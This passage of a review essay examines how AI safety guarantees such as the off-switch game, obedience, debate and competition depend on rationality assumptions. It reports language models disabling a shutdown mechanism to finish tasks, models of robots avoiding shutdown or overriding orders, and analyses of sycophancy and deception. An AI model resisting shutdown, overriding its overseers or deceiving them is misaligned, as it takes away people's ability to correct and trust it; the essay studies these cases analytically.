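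They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a program to imitate the group. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as they moved its model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. This is encouraging, but the test had only one unknown quantity. The better models also contained part of the correct answer by construction, which a researcher studying a new supervisor would not have.

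Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume the data point to a single best reward function, which is seldom true, and that they do not establish when their main condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee over all possible reward functions, while Hong and colleagues describe an average under extra conditions. A designer who wants to rely on the optimistic result has to show that the supervisor meets those conditions, which again requires knowledge about the supervisor's errors.

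### When irrationality makes preferences easier to see

A robot that knows a supervisor's noise level can learn from the supervisor's mistakes how much each action matters. A rational supervisor always approves both an action worth 1 and an action worth 10, so the robot cannot tell from the approvals which is worth more. A supervisor with a noise level β of 10 approves the first 52 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent.

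Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect with several kinds of bias. They simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and had a robot infer the reward function from up to 30 actions. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the robot knew the bias exactly, it inferred the reward function more accurately from simulated people with some degree of bias than from perfectly rational ones. This held for every bias except one based on how people perceive gains and losses.

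In a driving simulation, a robot had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had from how the driver merged between two cars. Identifying the reward function with certainty would have provided 1.39 units of information. The robot gained 0.70 units from a driver who planned three steps ahead and 0.56 from one who planned five. It learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four reward functions.

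The benefit disappears if the robot assumes the wrong kind of bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than learning nothing. In the running example, a supervisor who overrates every proposal by 12 points would approve everything, so approval would give no information about whether an action is good. But a robot that assumes the logistic rule with β at 1 would lower its probability that the action is bad from 40 per cent to 0.003 per cent after a single approval.

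A roughly correct model does much better. If the robot assumes the same noise but also allows for a bias of 10 points, the probability falls only to 25 per cent. Chan and colleagues similarly found that assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming random noise.

The experiments used simulations because nobody knows the true reward function of a real person. An experimenter could ask people what they prefer, but would then have to assume how their answers relate to their preferences. The simulations show what follows if a person has a certain bias, but not which biases real supervisors have.

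### Learning the bias from data

A robot could try to learn the bias along with the preferences instead of guessing it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It then adds one of two other assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

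One example is a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A noisy but unbiased planner is as likely to overestimate the work as to underestimate it, so the robot cannot tell which the student did. If the robot has seen the student miss other deadlines that they clearly wanted to meet, it can learn that they tend to underestimate the work.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how simulated people would move through a grid, given the layout and the rewards. They then ran the process in reverse to find the rewards that best explained new behaviour. Learning the simulated people's bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, which worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them. The experiment used 2019 networks, and better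 ones might reduce that loss, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions.

The second assumption suggests a way to test a supervisor. The robot's designers can mix proposals whose value they have established independently with the real ones. If the supervisor approves many that are known to be worth −10, the supervisor's approval of other proposals should count for less. This works only if the supervisor treats the test proposals like real ones and makes similar mistakes on both.

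The robot must also correctly model which options the person was considering. Suppose a supervisor values a small trial at 8, full approval at 5 and stopping at 0, but does not realise that a trial is possible, so they approve the action in full. If the robot assumes they considered the trial and rejected it, it will wrongly infer that they prefer full approval to a trial. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such mistakes, which in the worst cases lead a robot to learn the opposite of the true reward.

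### Forced choices between incomparable options

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person can also look noisy when forced to choose between incomparable options. But sometimes the choices show that simple noise is the wrong explanation. Suppose a supervisor cannot compare a fast proposal with a safe one and picks each half the time. The designers then make the fast proposal slightly faster. The supervisor always prefers the improved version to the original, but still picks it over the safe proposal only half the time. Under the logistic rule, the two even splits mean that all three proposals have the same value, so the supervisor should not consistently prefer one fast version to the other.

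This pattern rules out the logistic rule with a single set of values. The person may find the options incomparable, or their priorities may change from one decision to the next. Letting them answer "I cannot compare these" would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How people play the guessing game

Researchers often use the game of guessing two thirds of the average to study how people reason about one another. In experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average first guess was about 36, far from the equilibrium of 0. When a Danish newspaper ran the game in 2005 with a prize of 5,000 kroner, the average guess among 19,196 players was about 33. Many players guessed 33.3 and a smaller group guessed 22.2, as level-1 and level-2 players would.

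These results contradict common knowledge of rationality, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the players were rational. With an average guess of 33, the winning number is about 22, so a player who named 0 would have been far off.

A guess of 22 could come from someone who reasons two steps and stops, or from someone who could reason much further but correctly expects an average of 33. Only the second player would guess lower among game theorists. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the group or ask the players what they expect.

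Guesses fall when people play repeatedly, and most players choose 0 only after some practice. Kocher and Sutter found that small groups began with about the same depth of reasoning as individuals but learned faster. Guesses can fall even if players don't come to believe in one another's rationality. If everyone simply names two thirds of the previous average, guesses fall from 36 to 24, then 16, then about 11.

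### Language models in guessing games

The same ambiguity affects experiments with language models. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) observes that recent studies test whether models behave strategically but do not isolate how they do it. A model that names lower numbers each round may be reasoning about the other players or just continuing a trend. The paper proposes varying the feedback players receive and how strongly their results depend on one another. If the trend points down but the rules now reward a high number, a model that only continues the trend will name a number that is too low.

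In *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest*, Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (2026) had models of different sizes play repeated guessing games. Larger models tended to play more strategically and were better at tracking their opponents' future moves. Prompts built around beliefs, desires and intentions also exposed inconsistencies that were not apparent from the numbers alone. For example, naming 20 is a correct response to an expected average of 30, even if that forecast is poor, but not to an expected average of 60. Comparing a model's stated forecast with its choice is useful only if the forecast influences the choice.

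How well a model does depends on its opponents as well as its skill. Naming 0 works against copies of the model that also name 0, but against people who average 36 the winning number is 24. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that most earlier studies had language models play one another, and instead tests them against records of human play from MobLab, a platform for economic games. A model that consistently guesses too low in such a test may be overestimating people's rationality. A good guess is harder to interpret, because the game is famous and the model's training data may include what people usually choose.

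### Language models in dilemmas

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where successful strategies became more common. The models' opponents included tit for tat and Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then never cooperates again.

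Each company's models had a distinct and persistent style. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. Payne and Alloui-Cros also analysed nearly 32,000 explanations that the models gave for their moves. The models reasoned about how long the game would last and what their opponent was likely to do, and this reasoning affected their choices.

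Newer models have since replaced those in the tournaments, so the particular styles are now of historical interest, but the problem of interpreting them remains. A model that cooperates with a hostile opponent may be forecasting badly, or it may be pursuing a goal other than its score, such as behaving considerately. The experimenter assigns the points, but this does not ensure that the model aims to maximise them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) similarly note in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that language models can look irrational because people judge them by standards that differ from their training goals.

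Models also seem to differ from one another less than people do. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a range of open and commercial models with questionnaires from fields including psychology, economics and game theory, and found that the models were more inclined to cooperate than people and behaved more alike. This similarity matters if several models check the same proposal. Five reviewers who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach the right majority decision about 94 per cent of the time if they err independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

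These shared tendencies and persistent styles are systematic, but individual answers can still vary a lot. In experiments by Hägele and colleagues, this variation accounted for a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned. A company's models may therefore have a recognisable average style even if one answer is a poor guide to the next. Someone forecasting a model's behaviour needs repeated samples as well as a description of its typical bias.

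### Models that resist being switched off

One experiment closely resembles the off-switch game. As Benavoli and colleagues describe it, researchers gave language models several tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the tasks.

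This could reflect a preference for completing the work, a misunderstanding of the instructions or a mistaken guess about what the user wanted. When the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use for rules that take priority, most of the models became more likely to resist. This bears on which explanation is right, because a model that understood the instruction and simply followed the highest-priority rule should have resisted less.

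Further variations could test the other explanations. If a model still resists when no tasks remain, the goal of finishing them cannot be the reason. If it stops resisting once the instruction is made clearer, a misunderstanding becomes more plausible. Each test still assumes something about how the model's goals connect to its actions. The first, for example, assumes that a model with the goal of finishing its tasks can tell when none are left.

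## What happens to AI safety results when the assumption is relaxed

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of an action's value does best by deferring to a rational person. Observers can rarely tell from behaviour whether a real person and robot meet the conditions of that proof. Other safety results also derive a guarantee from the assumption that somebody chooses well. How much of the guarantee still holds without that assumption depends on who chooses badly and in what way.

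### Orders that may be mistaken

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. The robot hears each order before deciding whether to follow it, whereas in the off-switch game it gives up control when it defers.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is rational. A rational person always orders the best action, so the robot cannot improve on the order. If the person follows the logistic rule and makes random errors, the robot can treat the orders as evidence of what the person wants and act on its own estimate. On average, this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, and in the long run it does better.

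Suppose the action in the running example comes up repeatedly with the same value each time, and the person is right 80 per cent of the time. The robot should obey the first order, because an order to stop lowers the probability that the action is good from 0.6 to about 0.27. But if the person approves the action the first time and orders the robot to stop the second time, the two orders cancel out, so the probability returns to 0.6 and the robot carries out the action against the second order. Obeying every order is worth 4 per round. A robot that has heard many orders knows almost for certain whether the action is good, so it can get close to 6 per round.

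With a person who is right only 70 per cent of the time, obeying is worth 3, so the robot eventually gains 3 per round, rather than 2, by using its own judgement. It also needs more orders to learn the same amount. Milli and colleagues find that, in general, a robot gains more in the long run from disobeying a less rational person, but the gain takes longer to arrive.

These gains depend on the robot having the right model of the person. If it estimates that the person is right 55 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80, it overrides even a first order to stop. A simpler robot could ignore its prior beliefs and assume the person has whichever preferences make the orders most likely. This robot obeys the first order in the example whenever the person is right more than half the time. Milli and colleagues find that, unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it behaves the same way even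 if its estimate of the person's noise level is wrong. A designer who is unsure how reliable the person is may therefore prefer the simpler robot.

Omitting something the person cares about from the robot's model is more dangerous than including something irrelevant. Suppose the model includes speed but not safety. When the person stops a fast but unsafe action, the robot can only explain the order as a mistake. If no preferences in its model would make an order the best choice, the robot never follows that order, however often the person repeats it. Irrelevant features make the robot more obedient. It still does better than a robot that always obeys, though it may do worse if its model is missing features.

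Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a model that is too complex rather than too simple. They add that the simpler robot should nearly always obey a first order, so if it is about to refuse one, its model probably lacks something and it should go back to obeying.

### A robot with an error in its goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a wrong model can do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goal while helping to achieve it.

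In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which case applies and gives the robot an order. With probability 0.1, however, the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so it values the outcome worth −50 at +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it expects to get either 2 or 54. Even with perfect orders, the average result is

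0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Instructing the robot to shut down does not help. Shutting down is never the best choice under the faulty reward function, so the robot treats the instruction as one of the person's rare mistakes.

The result improves if the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction. The person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This yields a payoff of 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the instruction works if it can.

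Carey considers two ways of removing the robot's incentive to avoid the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robot shut down as well, so it achieves nothing. Compensating the robot for exactly what it loses by shutting down makes it indifferent, so trivial details determine what it does. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would leave the robot slightly worse off, but avoids the switch if, for example, the parts have some other use.

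Carey attributes the failure of the earlier theorems to their strong assumptions about the AI system's rationality. But the faulty robot is perfectly rational in the game-theoretic sense. Its problem is that its reward function is wrong and it does not consider that possibility. It has the kind of doubt that makes the robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defer, but only about one number in its reward function, not about the function itself.

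Smaller errors can also cause trouble. Suppose the robot in the running example puts the probability of a good action at 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the person is right 80 per cent of the time. The robot expects 8 from acting at once and 7 from deferring, so it acts. At the true probability of 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 4.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such robots should treat a shutdown order as evidence, citing Milli and colleagues on one side and Carey on the other. The two results are compatible, because disobedience helps the person if the robot's model is right and can be disastrous if it is wrong. The robot behaves with the same confidence either way. An off switch is meant for when something has gone wrong, so Carey's case, where the model is wrong, is more relevant to its design. Carey would rather rely on one small module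 that engineers can verify than on an entire reward function and prior being correct.

### A rational person who lacks information

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps both players rational. The robot may then have a good reason to bypass the person.

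In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The robot has code for the job, and only the robot knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both players. Not running it is worth 0.

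| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always defers, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. Running the code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0, so the person stops it, and 2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it. The overall average payoff is 1.

The robot can do better by running legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and deferring only when the code is modern. The person makes the same choices as before, but now both choices are correct. The two players get 5 on version 2.0 and avoid a crash on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The average across legacy and modern code is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

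The robot acts alone here, even though asking is free and both players want the same thing, because each has information the other lacks. A robot can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. In the file-deletion game, if the robot could tell the person which code it had, the person would know everything the robot knows and would choose correctly in all four cases, so deferring would be worth 2.

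Giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues show this in a version of the game with three operating systems. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot always defers and the average payoff is 1. When the person sees the full number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the robot runs one of the two types of code without asking. The extra information lets the pair run the code in every case except the one that loses 5, but only if the robot acts alone on one type. Letting the robot send a limited message can also make it defer less. In some games, a single additional message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

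Garber and colleagues also consider a less sophisticated person, who reasons at level 1 and does not ask why the robot is deferring. In the file-deletion game this person makes the same choices, so the result is still 7/4. In other games, giving such a person more information can lower the payoff. A robot that could choose what the person sees might then have a reason to withhold information, even though its goal is to help.

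The robot bypasses the person only when that raises the person's expected payoff, so none of this is a problem by the model's own standard. But that standard may be too narrow because, as Garber and colleagues point out, a payoff function may leave out part of what people want. If the person also values being asked, or if the robot has misjudged how bad a failure would be, the extra 0.75 may not be worth having.

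Another approach is to put deference ahead of payoffs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority. Deference and keeping the switch accessible come first, then truthfulness and avoiding large side effects, and the task comes last. Nayebi proves that this agent accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game. The guarantee no longer depends on the agent expecting to gain from being corrected. However, in the file-deletion game without messages, a robot that always deferred would get a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4.

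### Feedback that takes time and effort

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three assumptions of the off-switch result: that the game is played only once, that the person is rational, and that feedback is free. Small changes to any of them can produce a robot that avoids correction.

As in the signalling game, a robot whose payoff falls each time it asks will ask only if it expects to gain more than it loses. If each request to a rational person reduces the payoff by 0.5 in the running example, the robot asks only if the probability of a bad action is above 5 per cent. Repetition makes matters worse, because every answer leaves the robot more certain about what the person wants, and after enough answers it has no reason to ask again.

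Freedman and Gleave suggest treating acceptance of correction as a matter of degree, because a robot that sometimes avoids correction may still accept it where it matters most. For example, if a bad action would lose 1,000 instead of 10, the robot asks whenever the probability of a bad action is above 0.05 per cent. It skips a request only when it expects the benefit to be smaller than the loss from asking. But as in Carey's example, the robot has to recognise which actions could be disastrous.

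*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated supervision that can burden both the AI system and the person overseeing it. At each step, the system either acts or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can correct the system only if it asks. Overman and Bayati prove a guarantee for Markov potential games, in which a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing their own strategy. In these games, if asking burdens the system, any increase in its autonomy that benefits the system cannot harm the person.

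This result requires less reasoning from the players than most. They do not have to predict each other, because in these games players who separately learn to improve their own payoffs approach an equilibrium, though it may be a poor one. In the earlier game where the person decides whether to study a proposal, both players receive the same payoffs, so the game has the required incentive structure. If the person is not studying, a robot that switches from deferring to acting raises both payoffs from 1 to 2, as the theorem implies. Neither player can then gain by changing alone, so they stay at 2 although both could receive 5.

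Overman and Bayati tested the approach with two language models of 30 billion parameters each, one playing the AI system and the other the person. In tasks such as controlling a smart lock, the first model learned to ask at risky steps and the second learned to oversee them. At other steps, the first acted without asking and the second didn't oversee it. This is evidence that two learners can coordinate, but a human supervisor who becomes tired or bored may not respond to the same incentives.

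*AssistanceZero* (2025) is a more practical attempt to build a helpful system from the same kind of game. Earlier experiments used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and artificial goals such as collecting lemons, whereas this one uses about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It does not assume that the human partner is rational. Instead, a neural network predicts the person's actions, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan. The predictions can include mistakes the network has learned to expect, but they do not guarantee that the assistant will defer to the person.

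### Users who choose among competing AI systems

People can often consult several AI systems, none of which shares their goals exactly. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can protect the user. In their model, each provider wants to influence the user's action and first commits to a rule for how its system will converse. The user, who knows these rules, talks to the systems and then chooses an action.

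The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs matches the user's payoff to within an error ε. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each system's payoff rewards good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every company has a system, these biases cancel out.

A case with two providers shows how the proof works. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. One provider's payoff is the user's payoff plus a bias, and the other's is the user's payoff minus the same bias. Suppose a perfectly aligned system would get the user 0.9, but the user currently gets 0.7.

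1. Either provider could switch to the rule that the aligned system would use, which would raise the user's payoff by 0.2.
2. If the first provider does not gain from switching, the switch must reduce the bias term by at least 0.2.
3. The second provider would then gain at least 0.4 from the same switch, so it would make it.

The situation is therefore not an equilibrium. In general, the user loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned system. The argument requires the switch to have the same effect whichever provider makes it. This holds if an aligned system could lead the user to exactly the best action, because a rational user would take that action no matter who revealed it.

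Collina and colleagues then consider a user who reports their beliefs honestly during the conversation and chooses by quantal response, with a noise level β. An aligned system now needs only to give the user approximately correct values for each action. With n actions, the user's loss compared with knowing everything the systems know is at most

2ε + β ln n + estimation error.

The second term is a conservative upper bound on the loss from the user's own random choices. For the person in the off-switch game with β = 10, the bound is 6.9, while the actual loss from deferring to that person instead of a rational one is 2.7.

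The estimation error arises because the user learns only approximate values, and it unexpectedly shrinks as the user's choices become noisier. A nearly rational user may change their action because of a tiny difference between two systems' reports, so it matters which provider switched, whereas a noisier user hardly reacts. More noise therefore raises the second term of the bound but lowers the third, and the guarantee is weak for users who are nearly but not fully rational.

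The estimation error shrinks as the conversation gets longer, provided that the user's information and the systems' information overlap enough for one to partly replace the other, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Even with two actions and no alignment error, the upper bound on the loss falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after more than 10¹⁶ rounds of conversation. The true loss may be far smaller, but the theorem does not show that such a user is safe after a conversation of realistic length.

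A third version of the model avoids the problem by having the user evaluate each system in advance and then use only the best one. The loss is again at most 2ε, with no condition on how information overlaps. But the proof assumes the user will move to any provider that offers a better system. If users choose carelessly or stay with a familiar product, a provider has less reason to improve.

All three versions also assume that the providers play a Nash equilibrium and that their biases offset one another. Collina and colleagues tested the second assumption with 100 language-model personas that rated films. Measured against human ratings, the best weighted average of the personas' ratings had about 71 per cent less error than the best single persona. The plain average did worse than the best persona, so having many systems is not enough. If all providers share a bias, such as wanting the user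 to spend more time with their products, no weighting removes it.

### An AI system that is rational about the wrong world

Most of the results so far concern the person's limits, but Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that an AI system can settle into stable misbehaviour by choosing rationally under a wrong model of the world. They use a concept from economics called Berk–Nash equilibrium. The system's behaviour determines what data it sees. It then adopts the beliefs that best fit those data, out of the ones it can represent, and those beliefs make the same behaviour look best to it.

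The first application is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The system can answer honestly or agreeably, and users approve honest answers with probability *h* and agreeable ones with probability *s*. A system with a correct model answers honestly whenever *h* is greater than *s*. The misspecified system assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1, as if users rewarded either honesty or agreement.

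Suppose users approve 80 per cent of honest answers and 60 per cent of agreeable ones. A system that always agrees gets 60 per cent approval and infers that honest answers would get only 40, so it keeps agreeing, while a system that is always honest infers that agreeable answers would get only 20 per cent, so it stays honest. A system that starts with a mixture ends up agreeing if more than three quarters of its early answers are agreeable.

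Raising the approval rate for honest answers (*h*) to 95 per cent would not help a system that always agrees, because it never gives an honest answer and so never receives the higher approval. The designers have to push the approval rate for agreeable answers (*s*) below 50 per cent. Honesty is the only stable outcome if *h* is above 50 per cent and *s* is below it. If both are below 50 per cent, the system switches back and forth, because whichever kind of answer it is giving looks worse than the other.

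A second application concerns deception. Suppose successful deception is worth 10 to the system, honesty 5 and being caught −10. Deception then pays if the risk of being caught is below 25 per cent. The true risk is 40 per cent, so honesty is better. The outcome depends on which risks the system can imagine:

| Risks the system considers possible | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 5 to 20% | It always deceives, because even its highest estimate is below 25% |
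| 10 to 50% | Honesty is stable, but a system that never deceives also never learns the true risk and may try deception again |
| 30 to 60% | It is always honest |

With the penalty fixed at 10, the first system keeps deceiving however often it is caught, because the evidence cannot raise its estimate of the risk of being caught above 20 per cent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the system's beliefs matter and the size of the penalty does not. That is too strong, because their formula for the threshold includes the penalty. If the penalty were 20, deception would be worthwhile only at risks below about 17 per cent, so a system that had learned to estimate 20 per cent would prefer honesty.

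Xu and colleagues report that experiments with six families of language models, including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models, matched the predicted boundaries between safe and unsafe behaviour. The theory's main weakness is that it assumes the error that causes the unsafe behaviour. In the first example, a system that simply recorded how often each kind of answer was approved would learn to be honest once it had tried both kinds often enough. Designers can therefore look for beliefs that a system's own behaviour protects from correction, but the result does not show how common such beliefs are.

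Like Carey's robot, these systems are rational throughout. An assurance that an AI system chooses optimally is of little use without some assurance about what it can learn.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to help people judge claims they could not check alone. As Collina and colleagues describe it, two AI systems take turns arguing about a question, and a person then picks the winner. Each system's only objective is to win, so the game is zero-sum. The hope is that honesty is the equilibrium strategy, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

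Debate is a zero-sum game, so the equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy. If an honest debater has a winning strategy, it wins against any opponent. The liar therefore doesn't have to be rational for the proposal to work, but the honest debater must be good enough to find the winning arguments, and the judge must recognise them.

Suppose a false answer sounds more plausible than the true one, so that it wins 80 per cent of debates if nobody refutes it. The judge accepts a correct refutation 90 per cent of the time. If the honest debater finds the refutation with probability *f*, it wins with probability 0.2 + 0.7*f*, so it wins more than half its debates only if *f* is above about 43 per cent. With optimal play, *f* would be 1 whenever a refutation exists, but in training it might be lower. If the debaters usually miss the flaws in each other's false answers, training rewards them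 for lying.

A similar threshold applies to the judge, since an honest debater who always finds the refutation still loses most debates if the judge accepts it less than half the time. Random errors by the judge therefore weaken the incentive to be honest, and a consistent preference for plausible falsehoods can reverse it.

In later theoretical work, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues address part of this problem by studying which questions give the honest side a winning strategy that needs only limited computation and a limited number of human judgements. This replaces the assumption of unlimited skill with a requirement that a real system might meet. The human judgements still have to be right often enough.

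### Deterrence between states

States are also players in models of AI safety, and the other players may be hostile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would hold back from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

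A small game with invented payoffs illustrates the argument's assumptions. The leading state can race or hold back, and its rival can then sabotage the project or do nothing. Each pair of payoffs lists the leader's first.

| | Rival sabotages | Rival does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader races** | −5, −2 | 10, −10 |
| **Leader holds back** | −5, −2 | 0, 0 |

A rational rival that can see the leader's move sabotages if the leader races and otherwise does nothing. A leader who knows this holds back. As in the off-switch game, this prediction requires the second mover to be rational and the first mover to be confident of it. The leader holds back only if it thinks the probability that racing would bring sabotage is above two thirds.

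Carrying out the threat also has to be in the rival's interest. If sabotage risked a war that would lower the rival's payoff by 12 instead of 2, a rational rival would accept being dominated, and a leader who knew this would race. Deterrence would then work only if the leader thought the rival was likely to act irrationally, so more rationality does not always make deterrence safer.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) objects that states may be unable to observe one another's progress reliably. They could miss a breakthrough or see one where there was none. Either mistake can defeat deterrence even if both states are rational.

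Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the leading state is racing. Warning signs appear in 75 per cent of races but also in 30 per cent of peaceful programmes, so seeing one raises the rival's estimate to about 22 per cent. Sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 2, and doing nothing lowers it by 10 if the leader is racing, so sabotage is rational whenever the estimate is above 20 per cent. A rival that sees a warning sign therefore sabotages the leader, even though the leader is probably not racing.

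The leader can work out that racing brings sabotage 75 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of −1.25, and that holding back brings it 30 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of −1.5. It therefore races, although it would have held back without false alarms. Better monitoring would help more than better reasoning, because neither state has made an error of logic.

The two states may also disagree about which game they are playing. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) uses hypergames, in which each player has its own version of the available actions and payoffs. Given an outcome that looks irrational, Trencsenyi's program searches for versions of the game in which each player's action was part of an equilibrium. For example, a rival's strike on a leader that is holding back could be rational if the rival believes that the leader would race whatever the consequences.

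A program that searches for perceptions that would explain an outcome is useful for finding misunderstandings that diplomats could try to correct. But since the program can choose both sides' perceptions to fit the outcome, finding an explanation is weak evidence that it is the right one. The same problem arises when a modeller explains mistakes by changing a person's payoffs. An analyst needs separate evidence of what each state believed, such as intelligence reports or public statements.

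### The results side by side

The table lists what each guarantee assumes and what remains without it.

| Setting | Main assumption | Guarantee | What remains without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated orders (Milli and colleagues) | The person is rational | Always obeying is best | Disobedience helps if the robot's model is right and may do harm if it omits something |
| Shutdown instructions (Carey) | The robot's reward function and prior are correct | The robot has an incentive to obey | A hard-coded switch works if the robot cannot avoid it |
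| Private information (Garber and colleagues) | The person knows all that the robot knows | Always deferring is optimal | The best policy may bypass a rational person |
| Costly feedback (Freedman and Gleave) | Asking is free | Deferring to a rational person is never worse | The robot asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the cost |
| Repeated oversight (Overman and Bayati) | The incentives form a potential game and asking is a burden | Autonomy that benefits the system does not harm the person | No general guarantee, and even with the assumption the players may settle on a poor equilibrium |
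| Competing systems (Collina and colleagues) | The user is rational and can learn the best action | A loss of at most 2ε | A noisy user may also lose β ln n plus an estimation error |
| Sycophancy (Xu and colleagues) | The system can represent the true approval rates | Honesty if users approve it more often than agreement | Honesty is assured only if users approve it more than half the time and agreement less than half |
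| Debate | The honest debater plays optimally and the judge is reliable | Honesty wins | Honesty wins if debaters find enough flaws and judges accept enough refutations |
| Deterrence | Both states are rational and observe each other well | The leading state holds back | False alarms can make both sabotage and racing rational |
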